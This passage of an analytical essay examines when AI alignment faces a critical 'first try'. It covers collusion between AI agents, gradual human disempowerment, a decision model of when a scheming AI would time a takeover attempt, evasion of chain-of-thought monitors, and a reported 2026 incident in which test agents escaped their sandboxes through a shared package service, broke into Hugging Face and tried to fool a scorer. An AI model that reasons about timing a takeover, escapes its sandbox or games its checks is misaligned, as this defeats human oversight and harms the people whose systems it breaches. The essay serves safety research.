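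These results are only indirect evidence about misalignment. Two models might both miss a hard maths problem because it is hard, whether or not either would seize power. The results are more relevant to guarding, because an AI guard has to notice what another AI has done wrong. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of others and found that each gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after allowing for accuracy. Even an honest guard could therefore overlook faults that it shares with the model it is checking.

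Misalignment itself may also be correlated across AI systems. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out that the theoretical causes of misalignment, such as rewarding the wrong behaviour, are not specific to one company's way of training. It recommends that when a serious case of misalignment appears in any leading model, other developers explain why they don't expect the same in their own models.

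### Whether different models cooperate

A coordinated takeover also needs AIs from different developers to work together when nobody has asked them to. The nearest experiments concern price-fixing.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied AIs running simulated vending-machine businesses. In each of 20 runs, a group of AIs, usually four, competed for the same customers over a simulated year. Each AI started with $500, set its own prices and could email its rivals privately. The instructions were to run a profitable business, and they neither encouraged nor discouraged collusion or deceit. The runs involved 13 leading models and produced 2,583 emails.

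An AI classifier, backed by checks against the simulation's records, labelled 12.6% of the emails as misaligned. About 65% of those were false statements of fact, many of which may have been honest confusion. About 21% involved collusion, or between 2% and 3% of all the emails. In one such email, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed to Gemini 3 Pro that they both charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. An AI that had recently received a misaligned email from a rival had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back.

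The developers' averages were fairly close, at 15% for Anthropic's models, 12% for Google's and 11% for OpenAI's. Models from the same developer differed much more. Li and colleagues could not determine whether AIs behaved differently towards rivals from their own developer, because the answer depended on which model did the classifying.

Experiments on pricing alone give mixed results on whether variety among AIs prevents collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that it did when the AIs differed in patience or used different kinds of algorithm. Pairing a larger language model with a smaller one hardly lowered the final prices, though the two took much longer to reach them. Telling the AIs to avoid collusion also had an effect. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) tested markets with more than two firms whose models came from different vendors, and found that variety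 by itself did not reduce collusion. A single participant could determine how high or how stable prices were.

These results make it hard to assume that AIs from rival companies will stay rivals. But an AI that fixes prices cheats customers to make the profit its owner asked for. To take over, AIs would have to turn against their own developers, with much more to lose and probably under closer watch. An AI that readily fixes prices might never consider taking over.

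### How many must be aligned

Under a collective definition, only some of the AIs need to be aligned. If any k misaligned systems out of n could take over together, at least n − k + 1 must be aligned. For example, if any three of five systems could take over, three must be aligned. If a takeover would require all five, one aligned system is enough, provided it can raise the alarm and people listen.

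The aligned systems' faults also have to be independent of the other systems' faults. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI at one company that can't go rogue successfully without help from an AI at a second company. If the second company trains its AI in a notably different way, that AI is more likely to stay aligned when the first does not. Buying a guard from another vendor is a weaker precaution, because the two vendors may have used the same methods and similar data.

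The deadline is the moment when the group becomes able to take over, and it could pass without anyone training a new model. Companies might run more copies of existing AIs or put them in charge of more factories, networks and weapons. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then, he said, the collective would be much more powerful than humans and could clearly stop them from reversing the change. A company can't predict this moment by testing only its own model, because the danger depends on what everyone else has deployed.

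It also matters whether any one of the AIs could take over by itself. With ten independent developers instead of five, the chance that all the AIs are misaligned falls from one in 100,000 to one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one is rises from 41% to 65%. Encouraging more developers to build powerful AI in different ways therefore protects well against a group takeover but poorly against an AI that could take over alone.

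## Critical means the last chance to change course

Under all the definitions so far, the critical point comes when AIs become able to do something, such as take over or escape. But people could lose their last real chance to prevent a takeover years before any AI could carry one out. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo called this moment the point of no return and defined it as the day that people working on AI risk "lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". He was writing partly for people planning careers in AI safety, who need to know when it will be too late to help.

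In his first example, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon build and release their own, and there isn't time to persuade them not to. The AIs might take years to conquer the world, but nobody can prevent it any more. His other two examples involve only weak AIs. In one, narrow AIs throughout the economy are making so much money that it is politically impossible to slow their development. In the other, AIs are good at little except persuasion, and powerful factions have used them to make politics so tribal that governments can't take AI risk seriously.

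The point of no return depends on how long the remedies take. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that dangerous AI will arrive in ten years, and that either eight years of safety research or a treaty that takes five years would be sufficient. The last moment to start is then five years from now, when there is just enough time for the treaty. If dangerous AI is actually four years away, the last moment passed unnoticed a year ago.

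Kokotajlo also describes the point of no return as the date when "we" have significantly less influence over the future than before. That is a much weaker condition, because people can lose half their influence and still have enough to change course. The date also depends on who "we" are. In one version of the persuasion example, the community working on AI risk falls apart and might then be unable to help, but a government still could. He concedes that influence may fade over several years, in which case no single day is critical, and that the fading may already have begun.

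A commenter under Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) objects to this way of thinking, arguing that if AI kills everyone, there will of course have been some moment when that became inevitable, and that pointing this out adds no information. That seems right if the claim is only that such a moment exists. The claim becomes useful when it comes with an explanation of what would take away people's options.

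### Processes that people cannot or will not stop

Another commenter under the same essay proposed a definition of "first critical try" on which no AI needs a decisive strategic advantage. It has four conditions:

1. People have the option of starting some novel process.
2. Once it starts, they are unlikely to stop it, even if it is going badly.
3. If it does go badly, the odds of catastrophe rise greatly.
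4. There is a significant chance that it will go badly.

Requiring a significant chance of failure excludes Carlsmith's bottle of water, which almost certainly contains no poison.

The commenter deliberately counts both processes that people *cannot* stop and processes that they *will not* stop. People cannot stop a process if they would fail even by all acting together. They will not stop it if they could, but nobody is going to, perhaps because stopping is expensive or because everyone is waiting for somebody else to go first. The two are easy to confuse because a company that would lose its customers to a rival can truthfully say that it can't stop the process alone, even if all the companies and governments together might be able to. Someone replied in the thread that no "we" currently exists that could ensure nobody in the world does some kind of research. The closest thing they know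 of is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which mainly controls access to physical materials.

The commenter worries most about a world in which everyone has powerful AI assistants that they can control individually. These assistants might make research ten times faster, but the commenter has heard no principled plan for controlling the resulting system as a whole. On this view, humans lose meaningful control as AI grows more capable, before AIs gain any decisive advantage. People could learn a lot about this danger while the stakes are still low, but the commenter expects that they won't learn enough without a huge effort.

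On the EA Forum copy of *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, the commenter Linch also separates critical tries from decisive advantage. People might make misaligned AIs integral to the world economy and realise the problem only when it was too late to remove them. Defences against a military coup might not help, because the AIs could gain resources in more mundane ways. Linch's examples from human society include payday loans, casinos and warranties on small items.

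titotal, commenting on the same copy, thinks people should abandon the phrase "first critical try", because nobody can reliably identify one in advance. People can only rule a try out afterwards, when an AI has rebelled and lost. This is an even bigger problem for the process definition, since a process may go badly without any rebellion for people to notice and defeat.

### How institutions could stop serving people

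Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe such a process in detail. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden jump in AI ability or any coordinated attempt by AIs to gain power. (Even a long-term correlated advantage leads to disaster only if AIs choose to seek power.)

Kulveit and colleagues start from two reasons why institutions broadly serve people: people steer institutions on purpose, for instance by voting or by choosing what to buy, and institutions need people to do the work. They think it is hard to see how much the second reason matters, because nobody has ever lived in a society where it didn't apply.

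In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to labour. Companies make what people want because people have money, which most of them earn by working. If AIs do the work instead, by default that money stops going to workers, and companies have less reason to make things for them.

Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to "rentier states", which get most of their income from oil or similar sources. Such states depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. With automated security forces, a government would also have fewer officers who might refuse an order, and it might be able to shut down protests before they had any effect.

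Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that destroyed its followers would have nobody left to spread it. But AIs could keep spreading an ideology that was disastrous for humans.

Fixing one institution can weaken another. If wages disappeared, the state could tax AI companies and pay everybody an income. But citizens would then rely on the state for their income at a time when it no longer needed their taxes.

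This can happen without anyone wanting it. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose business to companies that don't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise while AIs take over the first tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Workers who judge the change by their pay might therefore welcome it during the years when it is easiest to act.

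Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect a point of no return, but they don't estimate when it will come. They think people can still intervene, and they leave it to future research to find the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically weakened.

### Whether everyone would lose power

The critique *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025) argues that the most convincing versions of this story either rely on misaligned AIs or end with power concentrated among a few people. Even without wages, some people will own capital, and AIs can invest it for them. If AIs earned money of their own, governments could tax more than half of it. People with money would also still decide what culture to pay for.

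The critic finds it especially hard to see how the few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies would lose control if alignment were solved. Truthful AI advisers could warn them and help them reach an agreement. The critic guesses that scenarios where everyone loses power despite aligned AIs are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

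*Gradual Disempowerment* partly answers this objection. England's landed aristocracy owned capital and started the industrial revolution in a strong position, but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Ownership also depends on the state enforcing it, so people who live off their investments need the state to keep protecting them after it no longer needs their work. This reply is more convincing for a small shareholder than for a head of government. But if a few hundred people kept control permanently, the rest of humanity would still have lost it. The critic's objection is mostly about who would keep power, while a first-try argument can be about most of humanity losing it.

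David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, accepts a related point, which he credits to Ryan Greenblatt and others, that AIs aligned to a person or an organisation would naturally start working on this problem for them at some stage. He therefore thinks gradual disempowerment may be a subset or an extension of the alignment problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, treats it as a second phase. In the first, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse. If they succeed, they still have to find a stable arrangement in which they keep control of the future while AIs outperform them at essentially everything, or plan for a good future that they don't control.

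A different objection is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that restrains it, so society in these scenarios moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He points out that people act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Likewise, people who expect AI to take away their influence may organise against it while they still have some.

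This is a good reason to doubt that the slide is inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but they argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and that automated security forces could eventually make protest ineffective. If they are right, the opposition has to win fairly early. Jedlička doesn't assume that opposition would make things safer, since he thinks the social conflict over AI could be among the most serious disruptions.

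### Laws and incentives as well as models

On the other definitions, developers could in principle succeed by aligning the right models in time. On this definition, they might align every model to its owner and still fail, if the owners' incentives led them to use the models in ways that left most people powerless. Success also requires laws, taxes and markets that keep giving powerful people and organisations a reason to look after everyone else.

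These arrangements have to be in place while workers, voters and soldiers still have leverage, which may be before any model can escape or take over. Acting early may also be easier. In Kokotajlo's example of AIs in the economy, people wish they had built a political movement before so much money was at stake.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AIs' share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AIs make. Governments could also require human oversight of critical decisions, limit what AIs may own, and tax the revenue that AIs generate. They expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a limit the more value it makes them give up. A country that adopts one alone may also fall behind others. They write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

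People need to keep the ability to change institutions that work badly, but they don't need to get every institution right. A new tax that works badly is an ordinary mistake if voters can still change it.

### Many chances that people may not use

The critic also argues that because this danger would develop slowly, people can deal with it as it emerges. By then they will understand it far better and have powerful AIs to help. If so, most of the work can wait, and people can rely on the trial and error that first-try arguments rule out.

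The critic then tries to make the best case for the other side. Hundreds of officials, executives and owners might have to agree. They wouldn't expect to die, so their selfish reasons to act would be weak, and they might adopt ideologies on which nothing of value was being lost. AIs might not be able to settle the matter for them. One country's AI could vouch for another's only after inspecting its training data and code, and the second country wouldn't allow that because it would fear the inspecting AI would pass on what it saw. The critic finds this case more convincing than expected, but still thinks changes on that scale are unlikely.

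How much the extra time helps depends on why people fail to act. Suppose they have a 10% chance each year of acting effectively, until effective action becomes impossible. If the years are independent, the chance that they never act effectively in n years is 0.9ⁿ. But if there is also a 30% chance that the incentives are so bad that nobody will act in any year, the chance of failure stays above 30% no matter how many years they have.

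| Years in which people could act | Chance they never do, if the years are independent | Chance they never do, with a 30% chance of permanently bad incentives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 54% |
| 20 | 12% | 39% |
| 30 | 4% | 33% |

A slow process is much safer than a fast one if the years are independent, but if incentives are permanently bad, the risk never falls below 30%, however long people have.

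First-try arguments apply only once people can no longer correct their mistakes, so strictly speaking they don't apply to a process that people could stop but don't. But people who keep refusing to stop can lose the ability to, if each year of inaction gives AIs more of the economy and leaves people with less leverage. The last year in which people could have acted would then be critical, though they could also have acted in any earlier year. Launching a superintelligence is different because a single mistake could be enough to make correction impossible.

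For someone designing an institution today, the difference between being unwilling and being unable to change course may not matter much at first. An architect whose client will never pay for repairs has to design the building as if repairs were impossible. But if the problem is unwillingness, people can try to make themselves more willing. For example, a legislature could pass a law now that would restrict further automation if AIs' share of GDP rose above a set level. Later legislators would then have to vote to remove the protection rather than to create it, though they might well remove it.

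## Whether a gradual series of AI systems contains a critical one

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, thinks AI may gain power so gradually that it is hard to identify a critical moment. In his 2025 "non-review" of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he agreed with them that good intentions won't make AI safe, but he found their division of history into Before and After too binary. He expects a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and trusted with somewhat more.

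If alignment goes badly, Barak expects that models' tendency to covertly pursue their own goals will also change gradually. Current AIs aren't perfect at anything, so he expects some to get caught doing this. The harm would grow from minor to major long before any AI could kill everybody, and researchers could learn from each case. He therefore thinks people will have many shots at AI safety, although humanity is "still perfectly capable of blowing all its shots".

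He also tells the story of Bob the mock dictator differently. His Bob starts with an intern's work, moves on to a junior employee's, then manages a team of other Bobs, and perhaps one day runs a real town and then a province. The book's scenario requires every one of these Bobs to hide his intentions without a slip while he still makes mistakes at everything else.

*Continuity Assumptions*, an earlier essay, makes the same case in general terms. Gradual progress implies systems "somewhere in between", including some that try to deceive people and are bad at it. Researchers who can study such systems depend less on getting everything right the first time.

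### Yudkowsky's reply and Barak's concession

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that people on one side of the gap can observe their failures and learn from them, while failure on the other side kills the observer. He argued that moving smoothly from the first side to the second doesn't remove the need to generalise across the gap.

One commenter accepted this but thought it proved little. A machine that works in America usually works in Australia too, so two situations can differ and still be alike in the ways that matter. Yudkowsky's point shows that people will have to generalise, which is compatible with their probably succeeding. Another commenter replied that an AI able to take over with confidence has an incentive to defect that weaker AIs mostly lack. (The earlier point about AIs with a 10% and a 95% chance of success was this commenter's, not Barak's.)

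A third commenter asked Barak twice whether he believed AIs would ever be able to take over if they tried. The commenter compared alignment research to a football team's training, and said that if Barak didn't expect a match, that was the real disagreement and there was no point in arguing about how closely the drills resembled a match.

Barak replied that there is no single decisive test, since models are already in use. He sees a series of problems, in which people use what they learned from earlier ones to deal with the next. But he expects AI models to become deeply integrated into society's infrastructure, and he agreed that if all of them suddenly turned malicious at that stage, they could do any amount of damage, quite possibly up to human extinction.

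This comes close to conceding the first premise of the first-try argument in its collective form, since a failure across all those models could not be corrected. Barak doubts that it makes sense to treat them as one entity, and he hopes that people will by then have strong ways to measure, monitor and predict the risks. Those methods would have to be good enough before the models are that deeply integrated. His remaining disagreement with Yudkowsky is mostly about the third premise, which concerns how well lessons from earlier systems carry over. As another commenter told him, he seems to accept that people need to generalise and to be arguing that they can.

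That commenter also doubted that failures would grow smoothly in size. Current methods make failures less likely, but they don't rule out failures above a given size. Suppose each generation of AI fails half as often as the one before, but its worst failures do ten times the damage. A count of failures would show steady improvement, while the expected damage from the worst ones would grow fivefold with each generation.

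### Gradual progress can still be fast

Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book doesn't depend on an explosive jump in ability, although some critics read it that way. He notes that the AI in the book's story never makes such a jump. Expecting gradual progress also doesn't commit anyone to thinking that AI will be safe. The philosopher William MacAskill, in a response to *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, denies believing that things will be "totally fine as long as AI capabilities trendlines don’t change".

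The speed of AI progress matters separately from its smoothness. Barak thinks the only plausible route to a true singularity is recursive self-improvement, in which each model trains a better successor by itself. He says even this would take time. For example, if one model takes eight months to train, the next might take four and the one after that two.

This series is less reassuring than he suggests, because even small steps could leave researchers no time to learn between them. The first four models take 15 months in total, and all later ones, however many there are, arrive in the sixteenth month. If researchers need a month to understand a failure and change how they train, they can keep up with the first four models but then fall behind for good.

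Barak doubts that progress will follow such a series, because big gains in efficiency will probably require new chips and data centres, which take time to build. Kokotajlo, who also commented, agrees that progress will be fairly continuous but expects it to be too fast for people to catch and study several serious takeover attempts first.

### What changes gradually

One commenter tried to work out what is supposed to change smoothly. At first, people definitely don't have to get alignment right to survive, and later they definitely get only one try at getting it sufficiently right. The commenter argued that the number of tries can't shrink gradually, because it is hard to imagine an AI that kills everyone only if people fail to align it three times in a row. The commenter also doubted that there would be AIs aligned well enough not to seize power at one level of ability but not at a slightly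 higher one.

The commenter expected the probability that a failure is fatal to rise from near zero to near one over a fairly narrow range of ability, and compared this to exponential growth, where a small, smooth change in the daily rate can greatly change the outcome. A quantity that shrinks by 1% a day falls to about 3% of its original size in a year, while one that grows by 1% a day becomes about 38 times as large.

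The claim that the range is narrow is a guess. The range could be wide if defences improve along with the AIs, as Barak expects, because a more capable AI would then face people with better tools.

### When an AI would make its attempt

The AI safety researcher Nina Panickssery suggested on Twitter that progress could be continuous because an AI could be more or less likely to succeed at taking over. If so, an AI's ability to take over is a probability, and the AI has to decide when it is high enough to act on.

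Let S be the value an AI places on a successful takeover, F the value it places on a failed one and C the value it places on continuing to comply, with C above F. (The letters have different meanings from those in the earlier formula for going rogue, though the reasoning is the same.) If the AI thinks its chance of success is p, an attempt is worth p × S + (1 − p) × F on average. That is more than C only when

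p > (C − F) / (S − F)

Suppose S = 100 and F = 0. If an AI's developers are about to replace it with a model that has different goals, complying is worth little to it, say C = 10, so it will attempt a takeover as soon as its chance of success exceeds 10%. An AI that expects its successors to share its goals can leave the takeover to one of them. Complying is then worth a lot to it, say C = 90, so it will wait until its chance exceeds 90%.

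| | Impatient AI | Patient AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value of complying (C) | 10 | 90 |
| Chance of success needed | 10% | 90% |
| Chance that an attempt at that point fails | 90% | 10% |

Barak's argument works well for the impatient AI, because nine in ten of its attempts fail and people can learn from the failures. Yudkowsky's argument fits the patient AI much better, because people would probably see nothing wrong until it was too late, even if its abilities had grown just as smoothly.

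In one commenter's example, an AI's chance of succeeding at a takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and its threshold for attempting one happens to be 23%. It behaves well for 22 days and commits to a takeover on the 23rd. Its behaviour changes abruptly that day, although its abilities improve no more than usual. Developers who watched only its behaviour would have had no reason to stop on day 22.

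The AI acts on its own estimate of its chance of taking over, which may be wrong. An overconfident AI would give people an early warning. An underconfident one might go for months without realising that it could take over, and then change its behaviour because of a single piece of information.

How long an AI waits also depends on what might happen to it in the meantime. Suppose that it cares only about taking over, that its chance rises by one point a day, and that each day there is a probability h that its developers catch it or replace it. Waiting one more day is worthwhile as long as

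(1 − h) × (p + 0.01) > p

which means that p is below 0.01 × (1 − h) / h. If h is 5%, the AI stops waiting when its chance reaches 19%. If h is 2%, it waits until 49%, and if h is 1%, until 99%. So developers who inspect their models thoroughly and replace them often may provoke earlier and weaker attempts, provided the replacements don't share the old model's goals.

### Making the change less sudden

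The commenter with the 23% example imagined a very cautious company that tricks the AI into overestimating its chance of success by five points. The AI then tries on day 18, when its real chance is 18%. If people contain it, they have a captured schemer to experiment on. The commenter wasn't sure what experiments to run and saw many problems with the plan. The plan would also do little against the patient AI, which would try on day 85, when its real chance is 85%.

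Barak objects that the calculation treats takeover as the only thing an AI wants. An AI that already ran a decent-sized company could use it for its own purposes instead of leaving everything to a successor. Smaller misdeeds like this have their own thresholds, which an AI might pass much earlier. For example, if an AI values successfully stealing some computing power at 60, complying at 50 and getting caught at 40, it will steal when its chance of getting away with it exceeds 50%.

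Another commenter thought an AI able to do moderate harm would be clever enough not to do it, because people would then shut it down or watch it more closely. It would behave well and try to pass its goals to the next model, perhaps through training data it had written. In the theft example, an AI that got caught would then also lose its chance of a later takeover. If that lowers the value of getting caught from 40 to −40, the threshold rises from 50% to 90%. Small misdeeds are therefore a useful warning, but a much less reliable one if the AI plans far ahead.

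Barak's second objection is that there will be many copies of each model and several companies, so some AI would give itself away even if they all calculated correctly. Having many AIs helps most if they differ. Suppose nine scheming AIs would each act once its chance of success reached a threshold, with thresholds of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and that their chances rise together. The first attempt would fail nine times in ten, and a failure would give people a good warning before the AIs with higher thresholds acted.

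But people have to use the warning. If they change nothing, their chance of surviving the first three attempts is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 50%

and their chance of surviving the first five is about 15%. If the AIs are all very similar, as Hubinger expects, their thresholds may be similar too, and there may be no weak early attempt at all.

One commenter, who had written a paper with Barak and others on scheming, doubted that companies would use such warnings properly. The commenter thought companies were already in a loop in which they see a problem, invest too little in solving it, and eventually find that it interferes with the product. By then the company can't afford to stop using the model, so it applies a patch that reduces the bad behaviour without eliminating it. The remaining misalignment is harder to detect, and the company goes on to train a stronger model.

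The jump disappears if an AI values compliance more than a successful takeover, because the threshold is then above 100% and no chance of success is high enough. For instance, if S = 80, C = 90 and F = 0, the threshold is 112.5%. Alignment is meant to produce this preference, but an AI with a threshold of 112.5% behaves the same as one with a threshold of 90% as long as the chance of success stays below 90%.

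### Whether anyone could tell

Good behaviour is evidence only against the kinds of misalignment that would have shown up by now. Suppose people give a new AI a 60% chance of being aligned, a 20% chance of being an impatient schemer and a 20% chance of being a patient one. It then behaves perfectly for so long that an impatient schemer would certainly have acted. The chance that it is aligned rises to 75%, but the chance that it is a patient schemer also rises to 25%.

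Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told Barak that people would probably be able to study scheming AIs in advance, but that the research could easily go poorly. In his example, schemers above some level of ability X can reliably avoid detection, while AIs working together can take over only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can then study only schemers below X, but their methods have to work up to Y. The schemers they catch may also be unrepresentative, because schemers that have trouble hiding differ in important ways from those that don't.

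Schemers just below X are more similar to the dangerous ones, but researchers will miss many of them, so they can't tell whether a method stopped the scheming or made the AI better at hiding it. Suppose researchers train 100 models, 20 of which are schemers, and catch 15. They change the training, build another 100 and catch 3. The new training may have reduced the number of schemers to 4, with researchers still catching three quarters of them. Or there may still be 20 schemers, and researchers now catch only 15% of them.

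Greenblatt suggested deliberately creating schemers that don't share goals with other AIs, since such schemers would have more reason to take risks or accept deals. He called his example relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible. Barak agreed that scheming is among the hardest things to study. He still expected useful results, though one might be that the problem gets worse with scale and nobody has a good solution.

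Reading an AI's reasoning has been developers' main hope of catching one that behaves well only on the surface. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and another AI can check that text for signs of bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a promising opportunity that may be fragile. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how people's ability to oversee AI is likely to change. AISI expected that ability to erode unless somebody intervened.

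AISI published a follow-up in December. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

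The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any reasoning, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had previously tested could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes. By this measure, the ability to reason without leaving a record had grown nearly sevenfold, which is a problem for arguments that rely on small steps between models. Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

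In another test, AISI's researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which a model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all its runs. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions.

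The models were following instructions, so the test measured their ability, and a real company should have better security than AISI's weakest sandbox. But the results illustrate how a threshold could matter. A schemer that wanted at least a 30% chance of getting out unnoticed would have stayed in that sandbox when the chance was below 15% and left when it was 45%.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives reasons to expect the trend to continue. Models that start out better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without writing it down, and training by reward can give a model more control over what it writes. These two abilities are imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but OpenAI concluded from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

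Barak's argument depends on failures staying visible, and these results suggest that visibility may be declining. If failures doubled from one generation to the next while the share that people noticed fell by two thirds, the number of observed failures would drop by a third, and a company could easily mistake that drop for progress.

An AI that recognises when it is being watched makes this worse. AISI found that models sometimes perform differently when they are monitored, as 凤凰网 also reported. Barak agrees that models are becoming more aware of their situation, and his co-author on the scheming paper expects the rate of observed misbehaviour to fall towards zero partly for that reason. Kokotajlo made the related point in the thread that companies will remove the kinds of misalignment their tests catch, so each generation will look better aligned than the last, while the kinds the tests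 miss could be getting worse.

This makes people less likely to recognise the critical point from an AI's behaviour, though it doesn't prove that current models are hiding dangerous goals. They might do better by estimating the AI's chance of success directly, from its abilities and their own defences, but those estimates also rely on tests that the AI could deliberately fail.

Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist and now chief scientist at Resolution, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% (Irving, 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME). His estimate is rough and reflects how many basic disputes about AI remain open. He doesn't expect anyone to settle them until it is too late to change course. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of the essay, he thinks an AI would need only four kinds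 of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents. Concealment is already increasingly common in the most capable models.

Irving wants AI development to pause now. If he is right about the disputes, a plan to continue developing AI until the critical point is near and then stop is unlikely to work, because people will disagree about whether it is near. Companies and governments could still tie precautions to something they can measure. For example, they could agree to restrict a model's access once its rate of unnoticed escapes from a standard sandbox passes 10%, without first agreeing on whether Yudkowsky or Barak is right.

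### What would change each side's mind

Each side has accused the other of ignoring evidence. Barak complained that no advance in alignment seems able to change Yudkowsky and Soares's minds, because any such advance would come from Before. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's (2025) essay on the book makes a similar complaint in its title, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

Barak asked what evidence from current AIs would make a difference. One commenter who shares the book's worries said either of two results would substantially change their expectations, though probably not their overall conclusion. The first was models scoring close to zero on every kind of misbehaviour that companies say they have under control, such as deleting codebases or lying in their reasoning. The second was researchers fully explaining how GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019, works.

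Barak's co-author warned against the first of these tests, because a company that tries to eliminate observed misbehaviour may only teach its models to hide it. The second test is more informative, since a small model couldn't mislead researchers who fully understood it. But there would still be a very large gap between GPT-2 Small and a frontier model.

Barak named some observations that would move him towards Yudkowsky and Soares's position. One is AIs crossing a threshold after which they behave completely strategically. Another is a new method that makes AI more and more intelligent without needing more computing power. The new method would be hard to miss, but the threshold could be hard to detect, because an AI that had crossed it would have good reason to hide that.

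Visible failures alone won't settle whether a gradual series of AI systems contains a critical one. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. Barak had predicted failures of growing size, so these support his view. They would support the pessimists if companies responded only with patches and the next failure was both larger and harder to see.

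Evidence about detection would be more useful to both sides. Researchers could secretly train some models to scheme and ask independent teams to find them, repeating the exercise with each generation. If the teams kept finding nearly all of them as the models became more capable, Yudkowsky's side should become more hopeful, although models trained to scheme may be easier to find than ones that become schemers by accident. If a company discovered that one of its models had been misbehaving for months without any monitor detecting it, Barak should worry more, because the many attempts he counts on help only if people notice when they fail.

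## What the AI escapes of 2026 show about the definitions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. This escape is the best documented of the year, so it is a good test of the definitions.

### What the agents did

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate, and never meant to release it. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents involved, which were copies of a model that worked through tasks by themselves using tools such as a command line. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reports their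 findings, estimates that about 95% of these agents ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

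Each agent had its own sandbox, with no internet connection and no approved way to contact the others. But the sandboxes shared a service for installing software packages. The agents discovered that they could use this service to leave messages for one another, and they reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in it. OpenAI had also left off many of the safeguards it uses for customers, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

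Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and fail any agent that had cheated, so hundreds of them tried to fool it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face concluded in its technical timeline of 27 July (quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026) that they wanted to steal the solutions. Either way, the attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its flag.

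The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took over four and a half days, nearly three a minute. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets.

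### Sixty-nine days

The break-in took a few days, but the behaviour that led to it began during training two months earlier. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI.

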